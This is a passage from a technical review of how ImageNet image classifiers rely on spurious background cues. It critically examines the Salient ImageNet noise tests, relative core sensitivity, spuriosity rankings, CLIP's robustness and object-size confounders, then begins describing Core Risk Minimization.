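Here $z$ contains one random number for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Most tests use $\sigma = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.1 where the mask is 0.4. The image stays the same where the mask is 0.

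Singla and Feizi add noise to the region instead of painting it black, which would be simpler. ImageNet classifiers have not trained on pictures with black patches, so errors might come from the unfamiliar patch and not from the missing information. Noise leaves the content visible, which also limits the damage when a mask covers the wrong area. At a noise strength of 0.25, people can still see what the picture shows, so a good classifier should keep its prediction.

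The noise is still large compared with the changes used in adversarial training. Its average Euclidean length is between 25 and 56 in the 15 classes for which the paper gives figures, while the robust model was trained on changes of length at most 3. However, those changes were chosen to mislead the model as much as possible, whereas the noise is random.

Singla and colleagues reason that if a model does not use a region, adding noise there should have no effect, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model does use it. This is only approximately true. A neural feature averages over all positions in the image, so noise on the water could activate an unrelated feature, such as one for grainy textures, and raise the score of another class. The classifier would then make more errors even if it never treated water as evidence for "otter".

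### Core accuracy and spurious accuracy

The names of the two main measures are confusing because each measure is named after the region left intact. Core accuracy is accuracy with noise added to the spurious regions, so the classifier has to rely mainly on the object. Spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise added to the core regions, which leaves mainly the context.

Suppose a classifier recognizes 90 of 100 otters in the original photographs, 85 when noise is added to the water, and 30 when noise is added to the otter. Its core accuracy is 85 percent and its spurious accuracy is 30 percent. High core accuracy and low spurious accuracy are desirable.

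### The drake and other results from 2021

Singla and Feizi first tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to one feature's region at a time, using the 65 images that most strongly activate that feature. Their most striking example is "drake", a male duck. Without noise, the network classified 95.4 percent of the images correctly. Adding noise to the region of either of the two spurious features, which seem to respond to water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, or 27 of the 65 images. Adding it to any of the three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, or three images.

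The comparison is somewhat biased toward showing that the water matters more than the duck. When the head is noisy, the network can still use the rest of the body. The two spurious masks probably both cover the water, so noise on either one damages most of the evidence from water. Adding noise to the whole duck would be a better comparison, but the paper doesn't report that test for this class.

Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, 34 had at least one spurious region where noise lowered accuracy by 20 points more than it did in some core region. This criterion is lenient because one large gap is enough, and a class with two spurious and three core features has six pairs of regions to compare. The paper doesn't appear to report how many classes had a gap of that size in the other direction. However, three of the 93 classes have no core features, so they could not have met the criterion.

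A spurious label says little about how much an ordinary network needs the feature. Feature 925, which seems to respond to water, is spurious for five classes, and noise on its region had very different effects on the ResNet-50:

| Class | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 |
| Hippopotamus | 27.7 |
| Black swan | 4.6 |
| Red-breasted merganser | 3.1 |
| American coot | 3.1 |

Feature importance is also a poor predictor of how much noise reduces accuracy. Feature 925 is the robust model's most important feature for the merganser, but adding noise to its region made the ResNet-50 misclassify only two more images. The sky feature for "sandbar" ranks only fifth, yet adding noise to its region lowered accuracy by 60 points.

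### When both regions get the same amount of noise

Surroundings usually take up more of a picture than one part of an animal does, so noise applied through a spurious mask tends to be larger in total. This was the case in 14 of the 15 classes for which Singla and Feizi give details. They therefore strengthened the noise on the core regions until its average length was about equal to that of the noise on the spurious regions. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of these classes.

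| Class | Spurious region, strength 0.25 | Core region, strength 0.25 | Core region, same total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 to 46.2 | 0 to 4.6 | 7.7 to 16.9 |
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 36.9 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0 | 41.5 |

Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar, and for most classes they are. Noise on the spurious region still lowers accuracy more than noise on the core region in 11 of the 15 classes. The two are nearly tied for the bulbul, and core noise lowers accuracy more for the jacamar, the coucal and the house finch, although the house finch figure may be a misprint. But the gap remains at least 20 points in only seven of the 15. If the other 19 classes behave similarly, the count of 34 would fall by about half.

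Matching the total noise across the two regions also biases the comparison, because it puts stronger noise on each pixel of the smaller region. The most convincing cases are those where the result holds with and without matching, such as "drake" and "wok". In "band aid", the two regions received almost the same amount of noise even without matching, and accuracy fell by 43.1 points with noise in the spurious region and 6.2 points with noise in the core region.

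### Four standard models

Singla and Feizi also calculated average core and spurious accuracy for the standard networks ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7. At every noise level, accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the noise was added to core or spurious regions. They conclude that these models don't distinguish between the two kinds of region, which they find unsurprising because ordinary training doesn't teach models to do so.

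The averages are weak evidence for this. Only 93 classes have spurious masks, while 229 have core masks, so the two drops come from different photographs of partly different classes. The average drops could also be equal even if classifiers depended strongly on context in some classes and not at all in others.

Individual classes differed a great deal. One network classified all the test images of "ostrich" and "triumphal arch" correctly without noise. With noise of strength 2.0 on the spurious regions, the network still recognized about 40 percent of the arches but almost no ostriches. A strength of 2.0 is twice the range of pixel values and practically erases a region. Some of the noise probably also spills onto the ostrich, since the masks have soft edges.

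### The 2022 revision

For Salient ImageNet-1M, Singla and colleagues changed the test so that both measures use the same photographs, namely all test images with at least one core mask. These images come from 985 classes. The other 15 classes have no core masks, but Moayeri and colleagues later showed, using noise and other methods, that classifiers rely especially heavily on context in them.

The researchers merge an image's core masks and widen the result by dilation, which gives a mask $\tilde{c}$. Everything outside it counts as spurious:

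$$x^*_{\text{core}} = x + \sigma\, z \odot (1-\tilde{c}) \qquad\qquad x^*_{\text{spurious}} = x + \sigma\, z \odot \tilde{c}$$

Core accuracy is accuracy on the first kind of image, and spurious accuracy is accuracy on the second. Both are averages over classes, so every class counts equally. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a pixel where the mask is 0.8 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the first image and 0.2 in the second.

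In the revised test, the spurious region now includes all of the surroundings, even if workers labeled none of the patterns there spurious, and any part of the object that the core mask misses. The test is therefore closer to a general test of foreground and background than to a test of the 630 spurious pairs.

### Relative core sensitivity

The gap between core and spurious accuracy is not directly comparable across models, because a model that noise hardly affects will have a small gap even if it relies entirely on the object. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise.

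Let $a_C$ be core accuracy, $a_S$ spurious accuracy and $\bar{a}$ their average. If $\bar{a}$ is at least 0.5, the gap is largest when $a_C = 1$. Then $a_S = 2\bar{a} - 1$, and the gap is $2(1-\bar{a})$. If $\bar{a}$ is at most 0.5, the gap is largest when $a_S = 0$. Then $a_C = 2\bar{a}$, which is also the gap. Taking the smaller of the two expressions covers both cases and gives the relative core sensitivity, or RCS:

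$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that the classifier is equally accurate whether the noise is on the object or on its surroundings.

ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.47 percent and a spurious accuracy of 57.59 percent. The average is 71.03 percent, so the largest possible gap is 2 × (100 − 71.03) = 57.94 points. The actual gap is 26.88 points, and the RCS is 26.88 / 57.94 = 0.464.

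CLIP ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer trained on images and their captions from the web. It classifies a photograph zero-shot by comparing it with short texts that name each class. Its core accuracy is 65.41 percent and its spurious accuracy is 55.83 percent. The gap is 9.58 points out of a possible 78.76, so its RCS is 0.122.

### What the comparison of 42 models found

Singla and colleagues calculated the RCS of 42 models. Convolutional networks such as ResNets averaged 0.41, and transformers averaged 0.23. The researchers suggest that transformers may rely more on spurious features because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images. The two zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest values, 0.12 and 0.14. Two CLIP models with a ResNet averaged 0.25.

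Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, but only when the training allowed large changes to the images. A ResNet-50 had an RCS of 0.46 with ordinary training, 0.48 when the changes were limited to 1, and 0.31 when they were limited to 3. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern.

Self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, lowered the RCS of ResNets by 0.15 and raised that of transformers by 0.10. With two of the self-supervised methods, ResNets and transformers had about the same RCS. Transformers that divide the image into larger patches had lower RCS.

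Networks with similar accuracy on the original images could differ in accuracy when noise was added to the surroundings. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 both classified a little over 87 percent of the original images correctly, but their core accuracies were 91 and 82 percent, respectively. EfficientNet-B4 and three other convolutional networks were more accurate with noisy surroundings than on the original images. This may be because the surroundings sometimes suggest the wrong class, as a car body does for "car wheel".

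### Errors that have nothing to do with noise

RCS has a flaw that affects many of these comparisons. When the average accuracy is at least 50 percent, the formula is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{e_S - e_C}{e_S + e_C}$$

where $e_C = 1 - a_C$ and $e_S = 1 - a_S$ are the error rates under the two kinds of noise. Both include errors that the model makes without any noise. These cancel out in the numerator but add up in the denominator, so they push the RCS toward zero.

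Two models can have different RCS values even when noise lowers their accuracy by the same amount. Suppose noise on the surroundings lowers each model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, and noise on the object lowers it by 20. If the first model makes no errors on the original images, its error rates with noise are 5 and 20 percent, and its RCS is 15 / 25 = 0.60. If the second model misclassifies 20 percent of the original images, its error rates with noise are 25 and 40 percent, and its RCS is 15 / 65 = 0.23.

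The comparison puts CLIP at a particular disadvantage because the other models have already trained on the test photographs. Without noise, ResNet-50 classifies 92 percent of them correctly, a much higher share than on the validation set. Zero-shot CLIP, which has not trained on ImageNet, classifies 73 percent correctly.

One way to remove the original errors is to divide the difference between the two drops by their sum. The paper doesn't do this, so the last column of the table is calculated from its published figures.

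| Model | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (limit 3) | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 93.6% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| ViT-T/16 (transformer) | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 | 0.34 |
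| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 | 0.38 |

ViT-T/16 lost 24 points when the surroundings were noisy, more than any other model, yet it has the fourth-highest RCS of the 42. After the correction, it has the lowest.

The correction removes the effect of adversarial training on ResNet-50 and shrinks it for ResNet-18. The difference between architectures remains, with a median of 0.89 for convolutional networks and 0.56 for transformers among models with ordinary supervised training. The corrected figure also has problems, such as going above 1 when adding noise to the surroundings improves accuracy, so it is better for checking the ranking than for replacing it.

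### Do transformers rely more on context?

The ranking may depend on the strength of the noise, even if the correction doesn't change it. Singla and colleagues took the formula for RCS from Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), who used it with the hand-drawn outlines of RIVAL10 in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They tested seven strengths between 30/255 and 210/255, with ten random trials per image at each strength.

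In that study, transformers had lower values than ResNets only in some cases, at low noise strengths. As the noise became stronger, the transformers' values rose while the ResNets' values stayed about the same. Transformers also did well when the researchers painted the whole background gray. The comparison of 42 models used only a strength of 0.25, or about 64/255, near the low end of this range. Singla and colleagues say that the earlier study also found transformers less sensitive to the object, but they omit how much that result depends on the noise.

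Training methods also complicate the comparison. Many transformers, including DeiT, train on heavily altered images to make up for having less data. In RIVAL10, DeiT's values were much lower than those of the original vision transformers, which trained on more data with less alteration. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the alterations made DeiT more sensitive to backgrounds. The alterations may instead have made DeiT so resistant to noise that the test is not very informative for it. In the comparison of 42 models, DeiT-B lost 1 point from noise on the surroundings and 4 from noise on the object, compared with 8 and 35 for ResNet-50.

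Comparing absolute drops in accuracy leads to a different conclusion from comparing RCS. For each spurious feature in their gallery, Singla and colleagues report how much accuracy four models lost when noise was added to that feature's region. In the first 24 examples, ResNet-50 lost 44 points on average, CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 43, EfficientNet-B7 lost 18 and the transformer ViT-B/32 lost 15. ViT-B/32 lost less than ResNet-50 in every example, though its RCS is only 0.18. The gallery seems to favor examples with large drops for ResNet-50, which exaggerates the difference. Still, these results give little reason to choose ResNet-50 over ViT-B/32 for a classifier that needs to cope with disturbed surroundings.

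With fairly weak noise, transformers lose less accuracy overall, and a larger share of their loss comes from noise in the surroundings. This doesn't establish that transformers rely more on context.

### CLIP and adversarial training

Wang and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the Salient ImageNet papers, later gave up the noise test for reasons that apply to all of these rankings. Noisy images are unnatural, so a model may respond to them differently than to a photograph without the usual context. Singla and Feizi had raised much the same objection to black patches. The results also depend too much on the strength of the noise and on how one measures its size. Some models have trained with noise and others have not, so their drops in accuracy aren't comparable.

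The claim that zero-shot CLIP transformers are highly susceptible to spurious features is poorly supported. Noise in the surroundings lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy by 7.7 points and ResNet-50's by 7.8. CLIP's RCS is low partly because it made errors on the original images and partly because noise on the object lowered its accuracy only half as much as ResNet-50's. Wang and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models did better on ordinary photographs without the usual cues than their accuracy on other photographs would predict.

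The finding on adversarial training has better support, but mostly from other tests. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared twenty adversarially trained models with ordinary ones on five datasets, some of which involve no added noise. The adversarially trained models consistently relied more on backgrounds. The effect was stronger when training limited the Euclidean length of the changes to an image than when it limited the largest change to any single pixel value. The audits' robust model was trained with the Euclidean limit.

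The paper explains this with a model that predicts a number $Y$ from a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta$. The worst possible attack of size $\varepsilon$ increases the size of the error from $|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle|$ to

$$|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q$$

If the attack has a limited Euclidean length, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. If a model puts a weight of 1 on a core feature and none on a spurious feature, this length is 1. If it moves half of that weight to the spurious feature, the length falls to $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$, so the attack does 29 percent less damage. The spurious feature is a worse predictor, but using it can still help because the attacker has to split a limited perturbation between two features.

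If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 in both cases, so splitting the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature varies on a larger scale than the core one. Consistent with this, Moayeri and colleagues found high RCS values on Salient ImageNet for models trained this way. Real networks are far from linear, but the argument gives a reason to expect the effect, which the noise test alone could not establish.

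### The same regions matter to different models

Comparing regions within one model avoids many of these problems, since the model's general resistance to noise affects every region. Wang and colleagues did this for all 5,000 class-feature pairs with ResNet-50 and a small DeiT, but damaged the regions in three other ways. They turned a region gray to remove color, blurred it to remove texture, or cut it into patches and rotated them at random to disrupt shape. For spurious features, they left out any part of the region that overlapped the core mask.

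The drops in accuracy for ResNet-50 and DeiT had a correlation of 0.72 across pairs and types of damage. The exceptions were mostly rotated patches, which often reduced ResNet-50's accuracy but had almost no effect on DeiT's. In one example, rotating patches of the books in a bookcase led to a prediction of "tobacco shop". In another, blurring a keyboard and desk helped the model recognize a desktop computer.

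These images are also unnatural, but three different kinds of damage would be unlikely to produce such similar results in two architectures if the regions didn't matter to both. Neuhaus and colleagues later reached a compatible result without altering any images, using photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object. The spurious features strongly influenced every model in their study that had been trained only on ImageNet-1k.

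## Ranking images by spuriosity and measuring the accuracy gap

ImageNet already contains photographs that lack a class's spurious features, such as otters without water, so this method doesn't need altered images as the noise test does. Wang and colleagues find these photographs by sorting each class's images by how active the class's spurious features are. They then compare a classifier's accuracy on the highest- and lowest-ranked images. Scoring the images takes one pass through the robust network.

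### The spuriosity of an image

The spuriosity of image $x$ for class $c$ is

$$\mathrm{spuriosity}_c(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of features that workers judged spurious for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ on image $x$. $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the images in the class. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a feature with a wide range of values from dominating the average.

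Suppose "otter" has two spurious features, water and grass. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Class mean | Standard deviation | Swimming otter: value | Standardized | Otter on a lawn: value | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 1.6 | 3 |

The spuriosity of the first picture is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The second picture has the opposite surroundings, but its spuriosity is also (−2 + 3) / 2 = 0.5. The score therefore works poorly for cues that rarely appear together. This problem can't arise in classes with only one spurious feature, where the ranking follows that feature. At least 129 of the 357 classes have only one, since the classes have 630 spurious pairs in total and 15 classes have five each.

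In the published ranking for "otter", the top images show rippling water and the bottom images show otters on land. The top images for "rhinoceros beetle" show human hands, and those for "lighter" show a flame in the dark. The lighters in the bottom images are much easier to see, so an image without the usual cue isn't necessarily difficult.

An image's spuriosity depends on the class it is scored for. For a photo of a monarch butterfly on a daisy, the flower feature raises the spuriosity if the label is "monarch butterfly" but doesn't count if the label is "daisy". The mean and standard deviation also depend on the class, so a spuriosity of zero means only that the spurious cues are about as strong as usual for that class. If nearly every image in a class shows water, an image with a negative score may still show some.

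### Comparing the top and bottom ten

A classifier's spurious gap for a class is its accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Each class has 50 validation images, so these are the top and bottom fifths. If a classifier recognizes nine of the top ten otter images and seven of the bottom ten, its gap for "otter" is 20 percentage points.

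The gap can understate how much a classifier depends on a cue. Suppose again that 45 of the 50 otter images contain water. Even with a perfect ranking, five of the bottom ten images would contain water. A classifier that recognized every otter in water and no otter on land would therefore have a gap of 50 points instead of 100. If the water feature did not activate on muddy rivers, some images of otters in muddy rivers would also rank at the bottom, which would shrink the gap further.

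Nobody has checked the low end of the rankings as thoroughly as the high end. Crowd workers looked at heatmaps only for the 20% of images in each class that most activate a feature. Wang and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen classes and found that the top ten validation images contain the spurious cues much more often than the bottom ten. The contrast is clearer in the training images because there are about 25 times as many. They consider this inspection enough because spuriosity is a qualitative idea. But people can label and count the images that show a cue such as water, as Hosseini and colleagues later did to check a ranking made without human labels.

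### The gap in 89 models

Wang and colleagues measured the gap for 89 models, including ResNets, other convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some were trained with labels, some without, and some adversarially, and several were versions of CLIP. Every model was less accurate on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average over the 357 classes.

The gap varied more between classes than between models. Wang and colleagues averaged each class's gap over all models and each model's gap over all classes. The variance of the class averages was 3.1 times that of the model averages. Some classes had a negative average gap.

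The models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the two lists of class gaps, and the average correlation was 0.69. The main text gives this figure as $r$, but one appendix gives it as $r^2$, which would make the correlation 0.83. It is more likely $r$, because the chart of correlations for all pairs also uses $r$. If so, one model's gaps account for about 48 percent of the variance in another's.

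### What ten images can show

A single image is worth ten points, so one model's gap in one class moves in steps of ten. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90 percent on images with strong cues and 70 percent on images without them. The standard error of the measured gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 points, so even a true gap of 20 points could easily come out as zero. Averaging over 357 classes reduces the error to about 1 point. The finding that models do worse without the cues is therefore solid, while a single model's gap in a single class says little.

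A class's accuracy gap, averaged over 89 models, is less reliable than one might expect because all the models are tested on the same 20 images. If three of the bottom ten otter images are blurry, every model's gap may be up to 30 points too large. Some of the variation between classes therefore comes from which photographs happen to be in the validation set.

The same accidents of image selection also raise the correlation between models' accuracy gaps. If 20 images from each class were split at random into two groups of ten, the average gap would be zero, but two models' gaps would still be correlated because models tend to fail on the same images. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5 across the images within a class, their random gaps would also have a correlation of about 0.5. The reported correlation of 0.69 should therefore be compared with the correlation for random groups,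 not with zero. Wang and colleagues don't appear to report that correlation. They write that their results are stable when they use a number of images other than ten, but they give no figures.

### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on high-spuriosity images also tend to be more accurate on low-spuriosity ones. To find models that depart from this trend, Wang and colleagues fit a line $\beta$ that predicts the second accuracy from the first. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the line:

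$$\text{effective robustness} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{bottom}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{top}})$$

For example, if the line predicts 70 percent accuracy on low-spuriosity images for a model and the model reaches 74 percent, its effective robustness is 4 percentage points.

Zero-shot CLIP models had the highest effective robustness, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest. Most other types of models were close to the trend line. The paper's introduction describes CLIP as the most biased and adversarially trained models as the least biased, but the results section and the appendix with the full results report the opposite, so the introduction probably contains an error.

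CLIP may be above the line without being unusually good at recognizing otters on land. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so it may be unusually weak on ImageNet's typical pictures, which would lower the accuracy the line predicts for it. The ranking may also favor CLIP because its features come from an adversarially trained ResNet that learned from ImageNet, so it tests cues that such networks use and may miss cues that only CLIP uses. This choice of features might also make adversarially trained ResNets do badly, although tests that don't use these features also found that these ResNets rely more on backgrounds.

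In the noise test by Singla and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of all 42 models. The two results are compatible, because that low score came partly from errors that CLIP made without any noise. The noise test also covers all the surroundings, while spuriosity includes only the features that workers labeled spurious, so CLIP could use the surroundings a good deal without depending on those features.

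*From What to How* (2025) supports CLIP's good result with a different method. It tested CLIP on pictures that resemble a class but don't belong to it, including 50 known cases of misleading cues in ImageNet and others found by examining CLIP's internal components. CLIP was less affected by misleading visual cues than linear classifiers were. It did worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained text.

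### Cues that mislead CLIP

Tests built around ImageNet models may overstate the robustness of a model trained on other data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for backgrounds that lower CLIP's own accuracy. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. For each class, they used a CLIP ViT-B/32 to find the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy, and they kept the classes in which the two differed by more than 5 points. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones.

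The CLIP model used to build the test recognized 98 percent of polar bears on snow and 71 percent of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 88 percent against the sky to 42 percent in trees. Its accuracy fell 30 points over the whole dataset, but that figure overstates its general weakness, because its own errors determined which backgrounds were in the test. The 20 other CLIP models lost between 9 and 24 points, so the backgrounds are difficult for them too. Models trained on ImageNet were more robust on these photographs than CLIP.

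Each kind of model thus does better on the test built from the other kind's weaknesses. Zero-shot CLIP ranked first among the 89 models, which is good evidence that it depends less on the cues found in the ImageNet audit, but not that it depends less on context in general.

### Training data or training method?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the 89 models that bias depends far more on the training data than on the training method. In their view, models trained on the same data learn the same biases, while the cues, and how closely they accompany the class, differ from class to class.

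Nearly all the models in the study were trained on ImageNet, so the study can show that much of the pattern across classes persists when the architecture or training method changes and the data stay nearly constant. It can't test whether changing the data would matter more. Testing the models on the same images also contributes to the correlation.

CLIP, which learned from other data, is the main exception. The class gaps of zero-shot CLIP models correlate least with those of other models, as expected if the data matter most. But CLIP is also trained differently and classifies images differently, so the data may not be the reason. A somewhat better comparison keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and fits a new final layer to ImageNet. The model's effective robustness then drops considerably. This suggests that learning from ImageNet's labels introduces some of the bias, although the new layer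 also replaces CLIP's method of classifying images by comparing them with text.

Neuhaus tested versions of the same architectures, trained on different datasets, on photographs that show a spurious cue but not the object. Models first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k tended to be less vulnerable than those trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. This supports the view that data matter, but doesn't show whether they matter more than the training method.

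The CounterAnimal results allow such a comparison for CLIP. The table shows how many points of accuracy CLIP transformers of two sizes lost between the easy and hard photographs, grouped by training data. All the models used the same kind of training objective.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 20.0 | 16.0 |
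| OpenAI's own dataset | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Data Filtering Networks, 2 billion pairs | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Five times as much LAION data reduced the loss by less than 2 points, while the more carefully filtered datasets in the last two rows reduced it by about 5 to 8, so the quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. Changing the model made a bigger difference than any change of dataset in the table. With the 2 billion LAION pairs, the loss fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest transformer. Larger models are also more accurate on the easy photographs, so some of the improvement may not come from using less context. Even so, these results don't fit well with the claim that data matter far more than anything about the model. A safer conclusion is that models trained on the same data tend to have similar biases.

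### When the photographs themselves are harder

Images without the usual cues may also differ from other images in ways unrelated to the cues. An otter on land might be farther away, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. The accuracy gap between the two groups would then include the effect of these differences.

CounterAnimal has this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their backgrounds and measured the accuracy gap again. For two of the stronger CLIP models, the gap remained at about 10 and 6 points. It should have disappeared if it had come only from the backgrounds, so the animals in the hard photographs are apparently more difficult to recognize even without their surroundings.

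Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. The model misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. For each error, the researchers made a heatmap of the regions that supported the wrong answer and checked whether it lay mainly on the animal or the background. It lay mainly on the background for 6.2 percent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3 percent of those on hard ones, or about 2.0 percent of all easy photographs and 3.4 percent of all hard ones. By this measure, background errors explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

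That method probably misses much of the effect of context, because a model can fail when a familiar background is missing, even if it doesn't rely on the new one. When the toy network misclassified the otter on grass as a marmot, most of the "marmot" score came from fur, so a heatmap for the wrong answer would lie mostly on the animal. Yet the network would have classified the otter correctly in water. The method would count such errors as confusions between similar animals.

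Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. The CLIP model's accuracy fell by 24 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points, so large differences between classes also appear in a test that starts from the same photographs. The editing may have altered some of the objects, which would make the measured drop larger than the effect of the surroundings alone.

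### Object size and position

Small and off-center objects are a likely confounder in the spurious gap. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured object size and centering for every ImageNet class using hand-drawn bounding boxes. The size score is the average share of the image that a box covers. The center score is 1 minus the distance between the box's center and the image's center, averaged over the class. Objects are usually central, and their boxes cover about half of the image on average. "Balance beam" has the lowest size score and "volleyball" the lowest center score. Workers had judged all five features of each of these classes spurious.

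The researchers then painted the objects out of the validation images and tested whether a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, still predicted the original class. It did so more often in classes with small or off-center objects, though the correlations were weak. The strongest correlation was for size and position combined.

To separate the effects of object size, position and background, Fatima and colleagues cut out the box around each object and resized it to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide. They pasted the square into the center or top right corner of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The background came either from the same image, with the object painted out, or from another image. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that classified 80.2 percent of the original validation images correctly.

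| Object size | Share of picture | Center, own background | Corner, own background | Center, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 25% | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| 56 pixels | 6% | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Shrinking a central object from 112 to 56 pixels on its own background lowers accuracy by 27 points, about as much as the largest average gap among the 89 models. A difference in object size between the top and bottom ten could therefore create a sizable gap or hide one. Moving the object to the corner on its own background lowers accuracy by only 2 to 9 points.

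Differences in object size probably make the measured gap too small for many classes. A neural feature averages its activation over the whole picture, so a photograph that is mostly water will tend to have a higher water value than a close-up of a wet otter. The otters in the top ten may then be smaller and harder to recognize, which would lower accuracy there. In other classes, an object may be both far away and out of its usual surroundings, which would make the gap too large. Wang and colleagues don't appear to report object sizes for the two groups, although bounding boxes exist for all validation images. *ImageNet-X* (2023) adds human annotations of pose, size, lighting, occlusion and other factors for each of these images. One could use these annotations to check whether the top and bottom ten differ in anything besides the cues.

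Object size also changes how much the background matters. Replacing the background of a central object lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by 17 points when the object is 112 pixels wide, but by 39 points at 84 pixels and 34 at 56. Two classes with equally common cues could therefore have very different gaps because one has smaller objects. This qualifies Wang and colleagues' explanation that the gaps vary because cues accompany some classes more consistently than others.

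The pasted images are artificial, with a visible rectangle around the object, so the exact figures don't carry over to ordinary photographs. Some of the loss also comes from what the new background shows. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues placed nine dog breeds and a turtle on backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as "snorkel" or "volleyball". The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.4 percent on the objects' own backgrounds to 35.6 percent on the misleading ones, with central objects of 112 pixels.

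The experiment also shows that the training method can matter even when the data stay the same. Fatima and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one without data augmentation and one with several kinds, such as erasing parts of images and blending images. Augmentation raised ordinary accuracy from 76.1 to 80.3 percent. But accuracy on 112-pixel objects in the corner of a random background fell from 46.6 to 36.4 percent.

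## Using the labels to retrain classifiers and find mislabeled images

Singla and colleagues used the masks to train new networks, and Wang and colleagues used the rankings to adjust existing ones. The rankings also revealed classes where the usual cue makes the object harder to recognize, often because the photograph shows a second object with its own ImageNet class.

### Core Risk Minimization

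Ordinary training minimizes the average error on unaltered images. Singla and colleagues minimize it on images with noisy surroundings and call this Core Risk Minimization:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

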